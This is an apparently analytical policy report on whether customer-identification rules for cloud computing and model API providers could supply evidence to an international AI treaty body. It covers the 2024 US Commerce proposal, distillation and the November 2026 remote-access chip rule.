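# Know-your-customer rules for AI model APIs and cloud services as a treaty reporting channel

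## What customer checks are and what treaty inspectors need

A know-your-customer (KYC) rule requires a company to establish who a customer is before or while serving them. The practice comes from banking. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, describe it as the cornerstone of US law against money laundering and terrorist financing. A US bank must identify its customers, look more closely at the risky ones and keep monitoring accounts after they open. When the customer is an organisation, the bank must also identify the beneficial owner, the individual who really owns or controls it.

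Egan and Heim wanted to extend this practice to companies that rent out computing power for training AI models. At the time, no US rule required those companies to verify their customers' identities. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed identity checks for foreign customers of cloud services, and others have since proposed or adopted checks for people who use AI models over the internet. The aims so far have been national, such as enforcing export controls. But if a treaty limited the training of AI models, the same companies would hold records of what foreign customers did with their machines, and some of those customers might be working for a government that was breaking the treaty. Whether those records would help international inspectors depends on what the companies can see and what the inspectors need.

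### Rented computers and model APIs

Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) is rented computing, storage or networks on which customers run software they choose. The customer controls the operating system and applications, while the provider manages the hardware, according to *Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS)*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards agency. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud sell IaaS. A customer with enough money can rent thousands of specialised AI chips this way and train a large model from scratch.

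*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) lists what cloud providers collect, based on privacy policies and conversations with large and small providers. A provider has the customer's name, billing address and card details, and the IP addresses (network addresses) from which the customer connects. It knows which hardware the customer rented and for how many hours, because it bills for them. To keep the machines working, it also measures their power consumption and the traffic between them. By design, it normally cannot inspect the customer's code or data.

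Billing records alone are enough to calculate the most computing a customer can have done, which is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each and the length of the rental. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 90 days, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. The maximum is about 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations. If a treaty capped training runs at 10²⁶ operations, that rental could not have broken the cap by itself, whatever software the customer ran. A second rental of the same size from another company would make a breach possible, and neither company could detect it from its own records.

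A model API lets customers send requests to an AI model that stays on the provider's machines. Customers cannot run other software on that hardware. The provider again has each customer's name, payment method, network address and amount of use. It also handles the requests and the model's answers, so in principle it can see far more of what its customers are doing than a company that rents out computers can. Heim and colleagues exclude such ready-made services from their definition of a compute provider, so a KYC scheme based on their work would not automatically cover model APIs.

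OpenAI by default logs API prompts and responses for up to 30 days to monitor abuse. According to *How long do you store my organization's data?*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, with exceptions for legal duties and for enforcing its usage policy. For eligible business customers, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) commits the company to keeping no prompts or answers once it has processed a request. It also previews an automated monitor that looks for misuse across many related requests and shows OpenAI's staff only the category and severity of what it finds. Under similar agreements, Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, the programs that flag suspect requests.

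Commercial pressure pushes providers to keep less data. In September 2026, after businesses objected, Anthropic dropped its requirement that users of its most capable models accept data retention (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*). OpenAI treats account, billing and usage records as a separate category, and its promises about content do not cover them.

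### Two ways around a limit on training

Under a treaty that caps the computing any party may use to train an AI model, a government that wanted to exceed the cap at home would need a large data centre, which foreign satellites might spot and inspectors might ask to visit. If it rented the computing abroad, the work would run in a building under another government's jurisdiction, among that of thousands of ordinary customers. Egan and Heim pointed to the same gap in US export controls as of 2023, when Chinese organisations that could not buy certain US chips could still use them through the cloud. They did not favour a blanket ban, partly because a provider can cut off a customer at any time, whereas nobody can recall a chip after it is exported.

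The other route is to copy a foreign model through distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another, with or without permission. The copier sends a stronger model a very large number of prompts and trains its own model on the answers. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses three Chinese laboratories of copying from Claude, says that a competitor can acquire powerful capabilities this way in far less time and at far lower cost than by developing them independently.

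Unless a treaty that caps computing also has a rule about copying, distillation could give a state much of what the treaty was meant to deny it without breaking the treaty. Another developer has already done the training that takes the most computing, perhaps legally, and copying the model may take so little that it stays under the cap. Anthropic, which supports export controls on chips, says large-scale distillation still takes advanced chips. If so, a cap would constrain copying somewhat, though less than it constrains training from scratch.

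### How inspectors check a treaty

*Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, defines verification as gathering and analyzing information to judge whether the parties to an agreement are complying. In the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow, most of this information came from the two states' own intelligence. Diplomats call these sources national technical means, which UNIDIR's *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019) describes as satellites and other remote sensing. From the 1980s, the treaties also required the two sides to exchange data and admit inspectors to confirm it, according to the US Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*.

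Treaties with many members often have a verification body, an international organisation that checks whether states comply. The International Atomic Energy Agency does this for nuclear material and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons for chemicals. Their permanent staff give all members access to checks that only a few could afford alone. Verification starts with declarations, which in arms control are detailed inventories of weapons, sites or materials. Inspectors then visit, either on a regular schedule or because somebody suspects a violation, which nonproliferation-elearning.eu's *Verification and implementation* calls a challenge inspection. Where the treaty covers private industry, a government office called the national authority collects companies' reports and passes them to the verification body.

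Companies file two kinds of reports, and banks file both. A declaration is a routine report of every activity above a fixed threshold, suspicious or not. US banks, for example, report transactions that exceed $10,000 in a day. A company files a suspicion report when a customer's conduct looks suspicious. If a company must declare every large rental of computing and an inspector finds an undeclared one, the omission is evidence that something is wrong. The absence of a suspicion report is much weaker evidence, because the company may have seen nothing, or seen something and thought it innocent.

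UNIDIR proposes judging a verification system by whether it has a reasonable chance of detecting a militarily significant violation in time for the other parties to act. It regards complete verifiability as neither achievable nor necessary. In the chemical industry, for example, monitoring every plant in the world continuously would be extremely expensive, while declarations, data analysis and random inspections achieve enough at much lower cost. This standard makes company records a more promising source, even though they will always be incomplete.

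UNIDIR also observes that a total ban is almost always easier to verify than a limit, because under a ban the existence of the forbidden thing is itself a violation. A treaty on AI training would very likely be a limit, so inspectors would have to pick out a forbidden training run from a large amount of permitted computing on the same chips.

UNIDIR argues that companies will open their files and sites only if they trust the inspectors with confidential business information, meaning facts about a company or its customers that would help competitors if disclosed. Verification bodies therefore restrict who sees the data, and some treaties let a site's operators cover equipment or switch off computers that have nothing to do with the treaty. UNIDIR found that the chemical industry's early fears about inspection had not come true. But unlike most of a chemical plant's secrets, a cloud company's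 records concern other people, many of them abroad, who never agreed to an inspection.

### Where diplomacy stands

No AI treaty with a verification body exists as of December 2026. Researchers have published designs for one, and the Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argues that AI arms control, like nuclear disarmament, will fail without a way to check commitments.

The nearest current diplomatic effort is the "Manchester Compact", which the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed on 30 November 2026. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) places that year's summit in Manchester. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the announcement from the Prime Minister's Office, lists four guardrails. Humans should be able to tell when AI is going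 wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be able to trust that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors. The plan provides for checks on developers, but it does not limit training or create an organisation to inspect states.

Even this much may be hard to agree on. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reports that in early September 2026 the G20's members, including China and the United States, backed an American preference for existing regulators over new AI watchdogs. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, lists American reservations and a very tight timetable among the obstacles. Any use of customer records by a treaty body is still hypothetical,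 so the evidence has to come from national rules, companies' current practice, and older treaties and reporting systems in other fields.

### Five questions for every case

Several parties must handle a customer record before an inspector can learn anything about a state from it. The five questions below follow the order in which they handle it.

1. Does the company know who the customer is? A name and a working card are not much to go on. Heim and colleagues warn that customers can fake much of the account information that cloud providers hold. There may also be a reseller in between, a business that buys access from a provider and sells it on to its own customers. Thorough checks are possible when the customers are few and large, but they are intrusive: the list that Egan and Heim suggest includes the home address, date of birth and identity number of each beneficial owner.

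2. Can it recognise the conduct that matters? For a cloud company this means telling AI training from other heavy computing without reading the customer's code. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that reached 95% accuracy on a set of more than 3,000 jobs, but the researchers behind such work had mostly run the jobs themselves, in tidier conditions than a commercial data centre offers. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) treats reliable classification from the data that providers already hold as an open question. Customers who want to hide can also divide the work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) advises inspectors to assume that a provider's seemingly separate customers may all be one coordinated actor.

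3. Must it report? A company can know a great deal about a customer and tell no one. A duty to keep records leaves them in the company's files until somebody asks. A duty to report moves them, and then it matters whether the law demands declarations, suspicion reports or both.

4. Can the report lawfully reach an international body? A KYC rule normally sends information to the company's own government, which may have no power, or no wish, to pass it on. Privacy law and promises of confidentiality to customers can stand in the way as well. Even the exchange of information between rival providers, which would help them notice a customer who splits work among them, may run into US antitrust law, as Egan and Heim note.

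5. Can that body check it? UNIDIR warns that a state in breach may use the verification system itself to claim a clean bill of health, so a report that inspectors cannot compare with anything else may do harm. They would want to set a provider's figures against satellite images, electricity use or a visit to the data centre. Timing matters too: an inspector who asks an API provider about a customer's conduct six months earlier may well find the bills, but by default the prompts will be gone.

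## The 2024 Commerce Department proposal for cloud services

The proposal began as a measure against foreign hackers and did not initially concern AI. The hackers had been renting American servers for theft and espionage, then moving to new ones before investigators caught up. Some went through foreign resellers, which might keep no record of their customers' identities. On 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which required the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities. The order also let the department cut off foreigners, or whole countries, that abused the service.

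Commerce asked for comments in September 2021 and received 21. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the text of the proposed rule, summarises them. Providers had no common practice for opening accounts, though they normally asked for an email address and a means of payment. Commenters generally supported verifying all prospective customers, but some thought that capable hackers would get past any identity check.

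In 2023 Egan and Heim argued for customer checks with a different purpose, to let the government see who was training the most capable AI models. Their scheme would apply only above a threshold for the total number of operations a customer's rented chips perform, which is available from billing records. They suggested starting at the amount of computing used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two leading models that year. GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million to train, so the scheme would have covered only a handful of projects. Providers would watch for customers approaching the threshold and check them before they crossed it. The government would review the threshold regularly, because better algorithms can produce the same model with less computing.

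Under this scheme, providers would keep records on every customer above the threshold but report only those who fit a high-risk profile. The profile might include being on a US sanctions list, having unclear funding, having strong links to a country of concern, or requesting far more computing power than leading models normally need.

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, went further on reporting. It directed Commerce to require a report whenever a foreign person used a US cloud provider to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks, whether or not the customer looked risky. It also required providers to make their foreign resellers verify customers. Commerce combined the two orders in one proposed rule, published on 29 January 2024.

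### The Customer Identification Program

Each US provider of IaaS would write and follow a Customer Identification Program (CIP), a procedure for finding out who its customers are. The provider would have to collect at least:

- the customer's name and address, and the places from which the customer will use the service
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or a cryptocurrency wallet
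- an email address and telephone number
- the IP addresses from which the customer connects, with the date and time of each connection.

Commerce left out national identity numbers, which Egan and Heim had wanted, because it thought that checking them would be too burdensome.

In its explanation of the rule, the department says that providers would collect this information from every prospective customer but verify only the foreign ones. But the draft regulation requires the minimum list only for foreign customers. The difference may matter little in practice, because a provider would have to make reasonable efforts to check any customer's claim to be American, and so would have to question everyone.

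The provider could verify a foreign customer using documents, other methods or both, as long as it formed a "reasonable belief" that it knew the customer's true identity. It would do the same for each foreign beneficial owner. The proposed rule defines a beneficial owner as an individual who exercises substantial control over the customer or holds at least 25% of it. If a company had five equal shareholders, none would meet the 25% threshold, and the provider would have to look for whoever controls the company.

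The provider would keep the identity records in its own files for at least two years after the customer closed the account or last used it. Each year it would certify to Commerce that its CIP was up to date, describe how it verified customers and detected large training runs, list its foreign resellers, and give the number of foreign accounts it had failed to verify. Commerce would learn a good deal about procedures from these certifications, but almost nothing about individual customers.

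Foreign resellers would need CIPs of their own. The US provider would collect each reseller's program, certify it annually and give Commerce a copy within ten days of a request. A provider that learned a reseller had not fixed a problem with its checks would have to end the relationship within 30 days. Commerce cannot fine a reseller in Singapore for keeping poor records because it is outside American jurisdiction, so the proposal would regulate such companies through their American suppliers, which Commerce can fine.

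Commerce could also impose special measures under the 2021 order. After an investigation, it could forbid or restrict accounts for a particular foreign person, or for anyone in a country where many people used American cloud services for cyberattacks. A measure would lapse after a year unless the department renewed it. The grounds are limited to cyberattacks, so Commerce could not impose a measure solely because someone trained a model in breach of a treaty.

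A provider could be exempted from most of the CIP duties by running an approved program to detect and deter abuse of its service. Commerce would consider whether the provider cooperated voluntarily with the police and shared threat data with other providers. An exempt provider would still have to report a foreign customer's AI training run, even though it had not been required to verify the customer beforehand.

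The civil penalty for a violation would be up to $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Deliberate violations could bring a fine of $1 million and 20 years in prison. Banking history suggests that enforcement matters more than the maximum penalty. According to Egan and Heim, US banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, and reports rose sharply after regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 that year.

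### The AI training report

A provider would have to file a report when it had "knowledge" of a transaction with a foreign person that resulted, or could result, in the training of a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks. Knowledge would include awareness that such a transaction was highly probable. Commerce could infer it from a provider's deliberate disregard of the facts, so a provider could not avoid the duty to report by refusing to look at an obvious training cluster. The rule would not require any particular kind of monitoring, but a provider would have to describe to Commerce whatever tools it used to detect such training runs.

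The proposed rule did not specify which AI models counted. Commerce would publish the technical conditions later, possibly including an amount of computing, and update them as technology changed. Order 14110 had set a stopgap of 10²⁶ operations, but the proposed definition contains no figure. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (i2Coalition, 2024), which represents mostly small and medium-sized cloud companies, data centres and web hosts, objected that almost any AI model could help someone with part of a cyberattack. It argued that without a number, a cautious provider would have to report every foreign customer who used AI. It also objected that Commerce planned to issue the conditions as "interpretive rules", which need no public consultation, even though they would determine who had a legal duty.

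The report would identify the customer, including its ultimate beneficial owner, along with payment details and IP addresses. The provider would also give the training run's estimated number of operations, its expected start and end dates, and information on training practices, apparently including the type of AI chip. The report would also describe how the customer protected the finished model from theft, and any security breaches in the past four years.

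A US provider would have to report within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it. A foreign reseller would have 15 days to report to its US provider, which would have to pass the report to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. Commerce could then ask for more information, due within 15 days.

In treaty verification terms, this reporting duty is closer to a declaration than to a suspicion report. But it begins only when the provider knows about the run, so a missing report may mean either that the provider broke the rule or that it did not know.

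### A laboratory that rents through a reseller

Suppose that a laboratory in one country rents 40,000 AI chips for 90 days from a reseller in another country, and the reseller rents them from an American cloud company. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, the laboratory can perform at most about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations. At 40% of full speed, it would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁶. Suppose also that Commerce had set the reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

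Before opening the account, the reseller would verify the identities of the laboratory and its beneficial owners. If the laboratory disclosed that it was training a large model, the reseller would report this to the American company, which would report it to Commerce. Everything would then depend on that report, as the table shows.

| Information | Who holds it | Would Commerce learn it? |
|---|---|---|
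| The reseller's name and its checking procedures | The American provider | Yes, every year |
| The laboratory's name, owners, payment details and IP addresses | The reseller | Yes, if somebody files a training report |
| Estimated operations and dates of the run | The laboratory, and partly the reseller and provider | Yes, if somebody files a training report |
| The number of chips rented, their connections and hours of use | The American provider | Only as far as the training report covers it |
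| The code, the training data and the finished model | The laboratory | No |

Suppose the laboratory lies and says it needs the chips to run an existing model for its customers. The American company can observe the machines, which the reseller may be unable to do, but only the reseller has dealt with the customer. The American company might still become suspicious, because a customer normally specifies the type of cluster and its networking in the order, and Egan and Heim note that these tend to differ between training and other uses. Lawyers would have to argue about whether an unusually large, tightly connected cluster amounts to "awareness of a high probability".

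The laboratory could also split the job between two resellers supplied by different American companies. Each half would be about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, below the threshold, and the rule would not require the two companies to share information. Training one model across two clouds would be slower and more awkward, but a government might accept that.

The worst case for an inspector is a reseller that works for the same government as the laboratory. It could have an excellent CIP on paper and report nothing to Commerce. The American company would have to act only once it had evidence that the reseller was not complying, and the best evidence would be in the reseller's own files.

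### Model APIs and foreign subsidiaries

The rule covers services that provide "processing, storage, networks, or other fundamental computing resources" and let customers run software that is "not predefined". An ordinary model API does not meet the second condition, so the rule would not require an AI company to identify its API's foreign customers. A state that copied a model through distillation would therefore leave no record under the rule while it collected the model's answers. A report might follow if the state later trained its own model on an American cloud and the training was large enough to cross the threshold.

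Some cases are less clear. Some AI companies let customers run their own code beside the model, which looks more like IaaS. Others offer fine-tuning, which means training a customised version of a model on data the customer supplies. The proposal's definition of training would include fine-tuning, because it covers any process by which a model learns from data using computing power. One of the proposal's examples also has an American company training a model for a foreign one. But the reporting duty would fall only on companies that offer IaaS, so a cloud company that also sold fine-tuning might have to report a job that an AI company that does not offer IaaS would not.

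Commerce's commentary makes the definition's boundary less clear. Commerce says there that the definition covers every service where a customer contracts with a third party for access to hardware, including content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to their readers. The i2Coalition replied that customers of these networks cannot run software on them in any meaningful sense. It argued that such a loose reading would also cover email and blogging platforms. A model API might fall under the rule on that reading too, but this would stretch the text a long way.

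The exclusion of foreign subsidiaries is a larger gap for a treaty. The proposal defines a US provider as a US person, which includes an American company's foreign branches but not the separate companies it owns abroad. Commenters had argued in 2021 that including subsidiaries would go beyond Order 13984, and Commerce agreed. If an American company's Malaysian subsidiary owns and runs a data centre, it can rent 40,000 chips to a foreign laboratory without identifying anyone or filing a report, although the rule would apply to a branch running the same data centre. A subsidiary that resold the parent's computing would probably count as a foreign reseller, so the gap is widest where the subsidiary owns the hardware. Companies could avoid the rule by putting their foreign data centres under such subsidiaries.

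The rule does not cover cloud companies with no American connection or developers that train on their own chips. Egan and Heim had left open the possibility of including in-house computing, since a large technology company with its own data centres can train a model without renting computing power.

### What the checks would cost

Commerce estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. The lower number is a core group of cloud providers. The higher one adds all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the United States, though the department admits that most of them probably do not resell cloud services.

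The proposal would cost industry between about $277,000 and $171.7 million a year, according to tables in the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal. These figures spread one-off costs over ten years at a 7% discount rate; at 3%, the range is about $271,000 to $170.9 million. The largest items in the high estimate are updating customer identification programs, at $72.8 million, and running the identity checks, at $71.5 million.

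The $71.5 million estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. Commerce allowed 20 minutes for each check, or about $39 of a manager's time. It also assumed, as the i2Coalition points out, that a firm would open between 100 and 1,000 relevant accounts a year. Multiplying 1,837 firms by 1,000 accounts and $39 gives roughly $71.5 million. A single large provider with a million new foreign accounts would spend over half that sum. The department's estimate of its own costs doesn't match its stated assumptions. It expected 500 notifications, each needing ten hours from each of two officials at $102.30 an hour, which comes to $1,023,000, but it gave the total as $409,200.

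The i2Coalition thought the estimate for industry far too low. It counted more than 17,000 American firms in the Census category that best matched the definition of IaaS. A 2022 survey of banks had found that a customer review cost between $500 and $4,500 and took 31 to 210 days. One of the coalition's members said a small company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million just to set up a CIP.

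The bank figures are a questionable guide to the cost of checking someone who wants to rent a small server, though they may be reasonable for a laboratory that wants to rent 40,000 chips. Even $4,500 is less than 0.01% of the $50 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train. Most of the expense in the proposal comes from checking the identity of every foreign customer, which Order 13984 required in order to catch hackers. A treaty covering only very large training runs could do without most of these checks. Egan and Heim also answered the complaint about cost this way, arguing that a high threshold places the burden on a few large companies and a few customers who can afford it.

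### Whether the checks would work

Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a large business lobby, argued that a CIP depends on criminals telling the truth about themselves. Hackers can use prepaid cards, disguise their location or take over a legitimate American customer's account. Foreign cloud companies generally do not check identities, and the industry lacks international standards like those that support banks' checks. The i2Coalition cited a 2023 report by a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications security, which found that identity checks were unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign hackers and might make fraudulent accounts more valuable. Both groups preferred programs that look for suspicious behaviour and warned of lost business abroad. Voci also warned of conflict with foreign privacy law.

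Supporters in the 2021 consultation had wanted checks on a broad range of services, to catch as much malicious activity as possible, and some had opposed any exemptions. Commerce presented the records mainly as help for investigators, who often find that a hacker has moved on and destroyed the evidence by the time they obtain a court order. It also thought that many providers already collected most of the information. It said little about the benefits and acknowledged that it lacked the data to weigh them against the costs. The advisory committee had not seen any rigorous study of the alternatives either, so both sides of the dispute over effectiveness relied largely on intuition.

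The objection is weaker when the customer wants to train a frontier model. A hacker may need one cheap server for an afternoon and can then abandon it. A laboratory that needs tens of thousands of chips for three months has to negotiate a contract, pay tens of millions of dollars and keep the same machines throughout, which gives the provider time to ask questions. But a government can afford a much more convincing false identity than most criminals can, including a real company with real employees.

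The two industry groups differed somewhat on what providers can see. The i2Coalition said providers could not tell when a customer was training an AI model. Voci proposed that providers report only foreign customers who used a specific amount of computing, such as 10²⁶ operations, on export-controlled chips and within a limited period, such as three months. He wrote that providers can normally observe all of these but have no direct access to a customer's training or security practices. The time limit would exclude customers who reach a large total slowly through ordinary work. He also wanted to leave out fine-tuning and limit the duty to certain countries of concern. The country limit would suit export controls but not a treaty, whose members would expect the duty to apply to all of them.

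Voci's legal objection may be the most serious. The Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law, bars cloud and communications companies from disclosing customer records without legal process, the customer's consent or some other narrow exception. He saw no exception that covered the training report. If he was right, a provider that complied with the proposed rule would risk violating the Act.

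### The proposal after 2024

Commerce accepted comments on the proposal until 29 April 2024 and does not appear to have issued a final rule since. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in an online collection of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted.

On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, Trump revoked Order 14110 but left Order 13984 in place. Commerce could therefore still finish the parts of the rule that rest on Order 13984, including identity checks by US providers and the special measures. The training report and the explicit duty to make foreign resellers run CIPs came from the revoked order, and would need a new order or an act of Congress. The training report would have been more useful for a treaty, because an inspector with only identity records could see who rents American computers but not which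 customers to ask about.

US policy has since moved towards controlling access directly. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to let Commerce regulate remote access to controlled chips (*House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). In November the administration restricted such access by rule, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

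Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of the House, tried to put identity checks into law. His draft bill for the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), dated 11 January 2026, would have given Commerce 180 days to issue rules requiring providers to verify their foreign customers. Providers would have had to send the result to the intelligence agencies and the federal cybersecurity agency whenever a customer was associated with a "specified foreign entity", a category borrowed from the tax code. According to its title, the bill is meant to find out whether such entities are training AI models in American data centres. But its operative provisions contain no computing threshold and do not require anyone to report a training run, so the agencies would have received a list of suspect customers regardless of what those customers were doing.

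By the summer, voluntary reporting seems to have replaced the proposed duty. On 26 June 2026 Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, announced a Cloud Security Act. It would amend existing law so that cloud companies could voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* still described it as requiring customer checks, in the same words as the January draft. The sponsors' own announcement, the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole*, supports the voluntary version. In it, Gottheimer says the bill gives companies the "legal clarity" to report, and the announcement explains that the law now generally prohibits them from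 giving customer records to the government. This is essentially the problem Voci had raised two years earlier. Neither version appears to have become law by December 2026.

Voluntary reports of suspicious customers would be much less useful to an inspector than the reports the 2024 proposal would have required. Companies would choose which customers to report, and they would have a commercial reason to overlook the large ones.

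### The five questions

1. Does the company know who the customer is? Under the proposal it would have known much more than a name and a card number, but the ownership test looks for individuals, and a treaty inspector is interested in states. If a ministry owns all of a laboratory, no individual holds 25% of it. The provider would record whoever controlled it, perhaps the director, and the rule's list of required information has no place for the ministry's stake.

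2. Can it recognise the conduct that matters? It can recognise heavy use of AI chips, which is why Voci's trigger is more practical than Commerce's undefined one. It cannot be sure that the use is training. A treaty could get around this by requiring a report of every rental above a certain size and leaving the customer to explain what it was for.

3. Must it report? The proposed rule would have obliged it to, within 15 days, but only once it knew about the run. Removing the knowledge condition would make a missing report much stronger evidence of a violation. It would also require a threshold that a provider could apply from its billing records.

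4. Can the report lawfully reach an international body? The proposal makes no provision for this. It requires providers to keep identity records from third parties unless the rule or other law permits access, and it does not say whether Commerce may share training reports with anyone abroad. Given the doubts about whether companies may even report to their own government, the United States would almost certainly need new legislation before it could join such a system.

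5. Can that body check it? Commerce planned to check mainly paperwork. It could have demanded a provider's CIP, assessed compliance and requested an audit of the provider's procedures. An international inspector would want to compare the reported operations and dates with the bills and the data centre's electricity use, but the two-year retention rule covers records of identity, not of how much computing the customer used.

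## The November 2026 US rule on remote access to AI chips

Since November 2023, a company headquartered in China has needed a US licence to buy advanced AI chips anywhere outside the United States, even through a foreign subsidiary. But it could still rent the same chips from a data centre in a third country without a licence. The US Commerce Department had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

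A new rule closes much of this gap. It took effect on 19 November 2026 as 15 CFR 744.24, part of the Export Administration Regulations, the US rules on exporting sensitive civilian and military technology. It is an interim final rule, so companies must obey it while Commerce collects comments and decides whether to change it. The Bureau of Industry and Security, Commerce's export control office, issued the rule, but its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

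### What needs a licence

The rule controls the chips and leaves most of the old position on cloud computing in place. A supplier needs a licence to ship advanced AI chips to a data centre, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if it knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing to a company headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places, so the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese. China is the main target, and the embargoed countries also include Russia, Iran and North Korea. Officials will decide applications case by case, according to the rule's text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

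The rule treats computing as significant above 12,000,000 total processing performance (TPP), the measure of a chip's computing power used in US export controls. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, explains that the threshold also applies across "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole. An operator therefore cannot stay below the threshold simply by dividing a customer's chips between buildings.

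The rule also covers later changes of use. Suppose a Norwegian data centre buys chips to serve local banks and two years later wants to rent 5,000 of them to a Chinese laboratory. It would need a licence for the new use. So would a company that had since bought the data centre, even if it had no part in buying the chips. Without this provision, an operator could name harmless customers when ordering the chips and switch to other customers after delivery.

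Data centres that were already serving such customers when Commerce published the rule have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". This threat to withhold future shipments may reflect doubt about how far Commerce can penalise an operator that exports nothing new and only keeps renting out the chips it has. The rule also makes claims, which Morrison Foerster calls contestable, about the legal status of earlier deployments that Chinese companies used remotely.

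Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop or social network shows its users, need no licence under this control because Commerce does not think they pose the same threat. But they can run on the same chips as other AI models, so an operator relying on the exception has to know what its customer is doing. Classifying a customer's work from outside is still an unsolved problem.

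Comments are open until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster advises companies to address the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites. Commenters could also ask whether an operator must add its customers' use together, because Commerce's explanation refers in one place to computing for "companies" and in another to computing for "an entity". If a data centre has ten unrelated Chinese customers, each using 100 chips, the count could be 1,000 chips in total or 100 for each customer.

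### From the threshold to a training run

TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is processing. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. The threshold converts as follows:

1. One H100 has a TPP of 989 × 16, or about 15,800.
2. The threshold is therefore 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800, or about 760 chips.
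3. Together these perform 760 × 989 trillion, or about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second at full speed.
4. There are 7,776,000 seconds in 90 days, so the maximum is about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations.
5. At 40% of full speed, the total is about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

The result depends on the assumed speed of the chips and the bit length of the numbers they process. Large training runs never reach full speed, and 40% of full speed is a reasonable working assumption. An H100 can process 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, which leaves its TPP unchanged but doubles the operations, to about 4.7 × 10²⁴. The type of chip matters much less, because fewer of the faster chips are needed to reach the threshold. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so roughly 330 of them reach it.

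A treaty cap of 10²⁶ operations would be about 43 times the 16-bit result. Reaching it in 90 days would take about 33,000 H100s, so the US rule applies to customers far too small to break such a cap in that time.

This low threshold makes it much harder to hide a large run by splitting it. The hypothetical laboratory that rented 40,000 chips could escape the 2024 proposal's reporting threshold by dividing the job between two resellers. Under the new rule, each half would still be about 26 times the threshold. To stay below the threshold, the laboratory would have to spread the chips across at least 53 data centres that did not count as linked, and connecting them to train one model might make them count as linked.

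TPP does not account for how long chips are used, however. As the rule is written, a Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s for a day exceeds the threshold, although at 40% of full speed it can perform only about 3.4 × 10²² operations. A company that rents 700 for three years stays below the threshold but can perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ at the same speed, several hundred times as many. Capacity is easier to check than accumulated use, because an operator knows it when the contract is signed and an inspector can count chips. But a treaty that limited total operations would also need the rental dates.

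### Earlier rules and a bill in Congress

Commerce had tried a broader approach in the AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule would have sorted countries into three tiers. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, the first tier would have been exempt from licensing, the second could have expected approval and the third, which included China, could have expected refusal. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the rule's official text, also controlled the weights of certain advanced closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The rule also told cloud providers to treat foreign customers training such models on rented machines as a "red flag", a warning sign that should prompt further questions.

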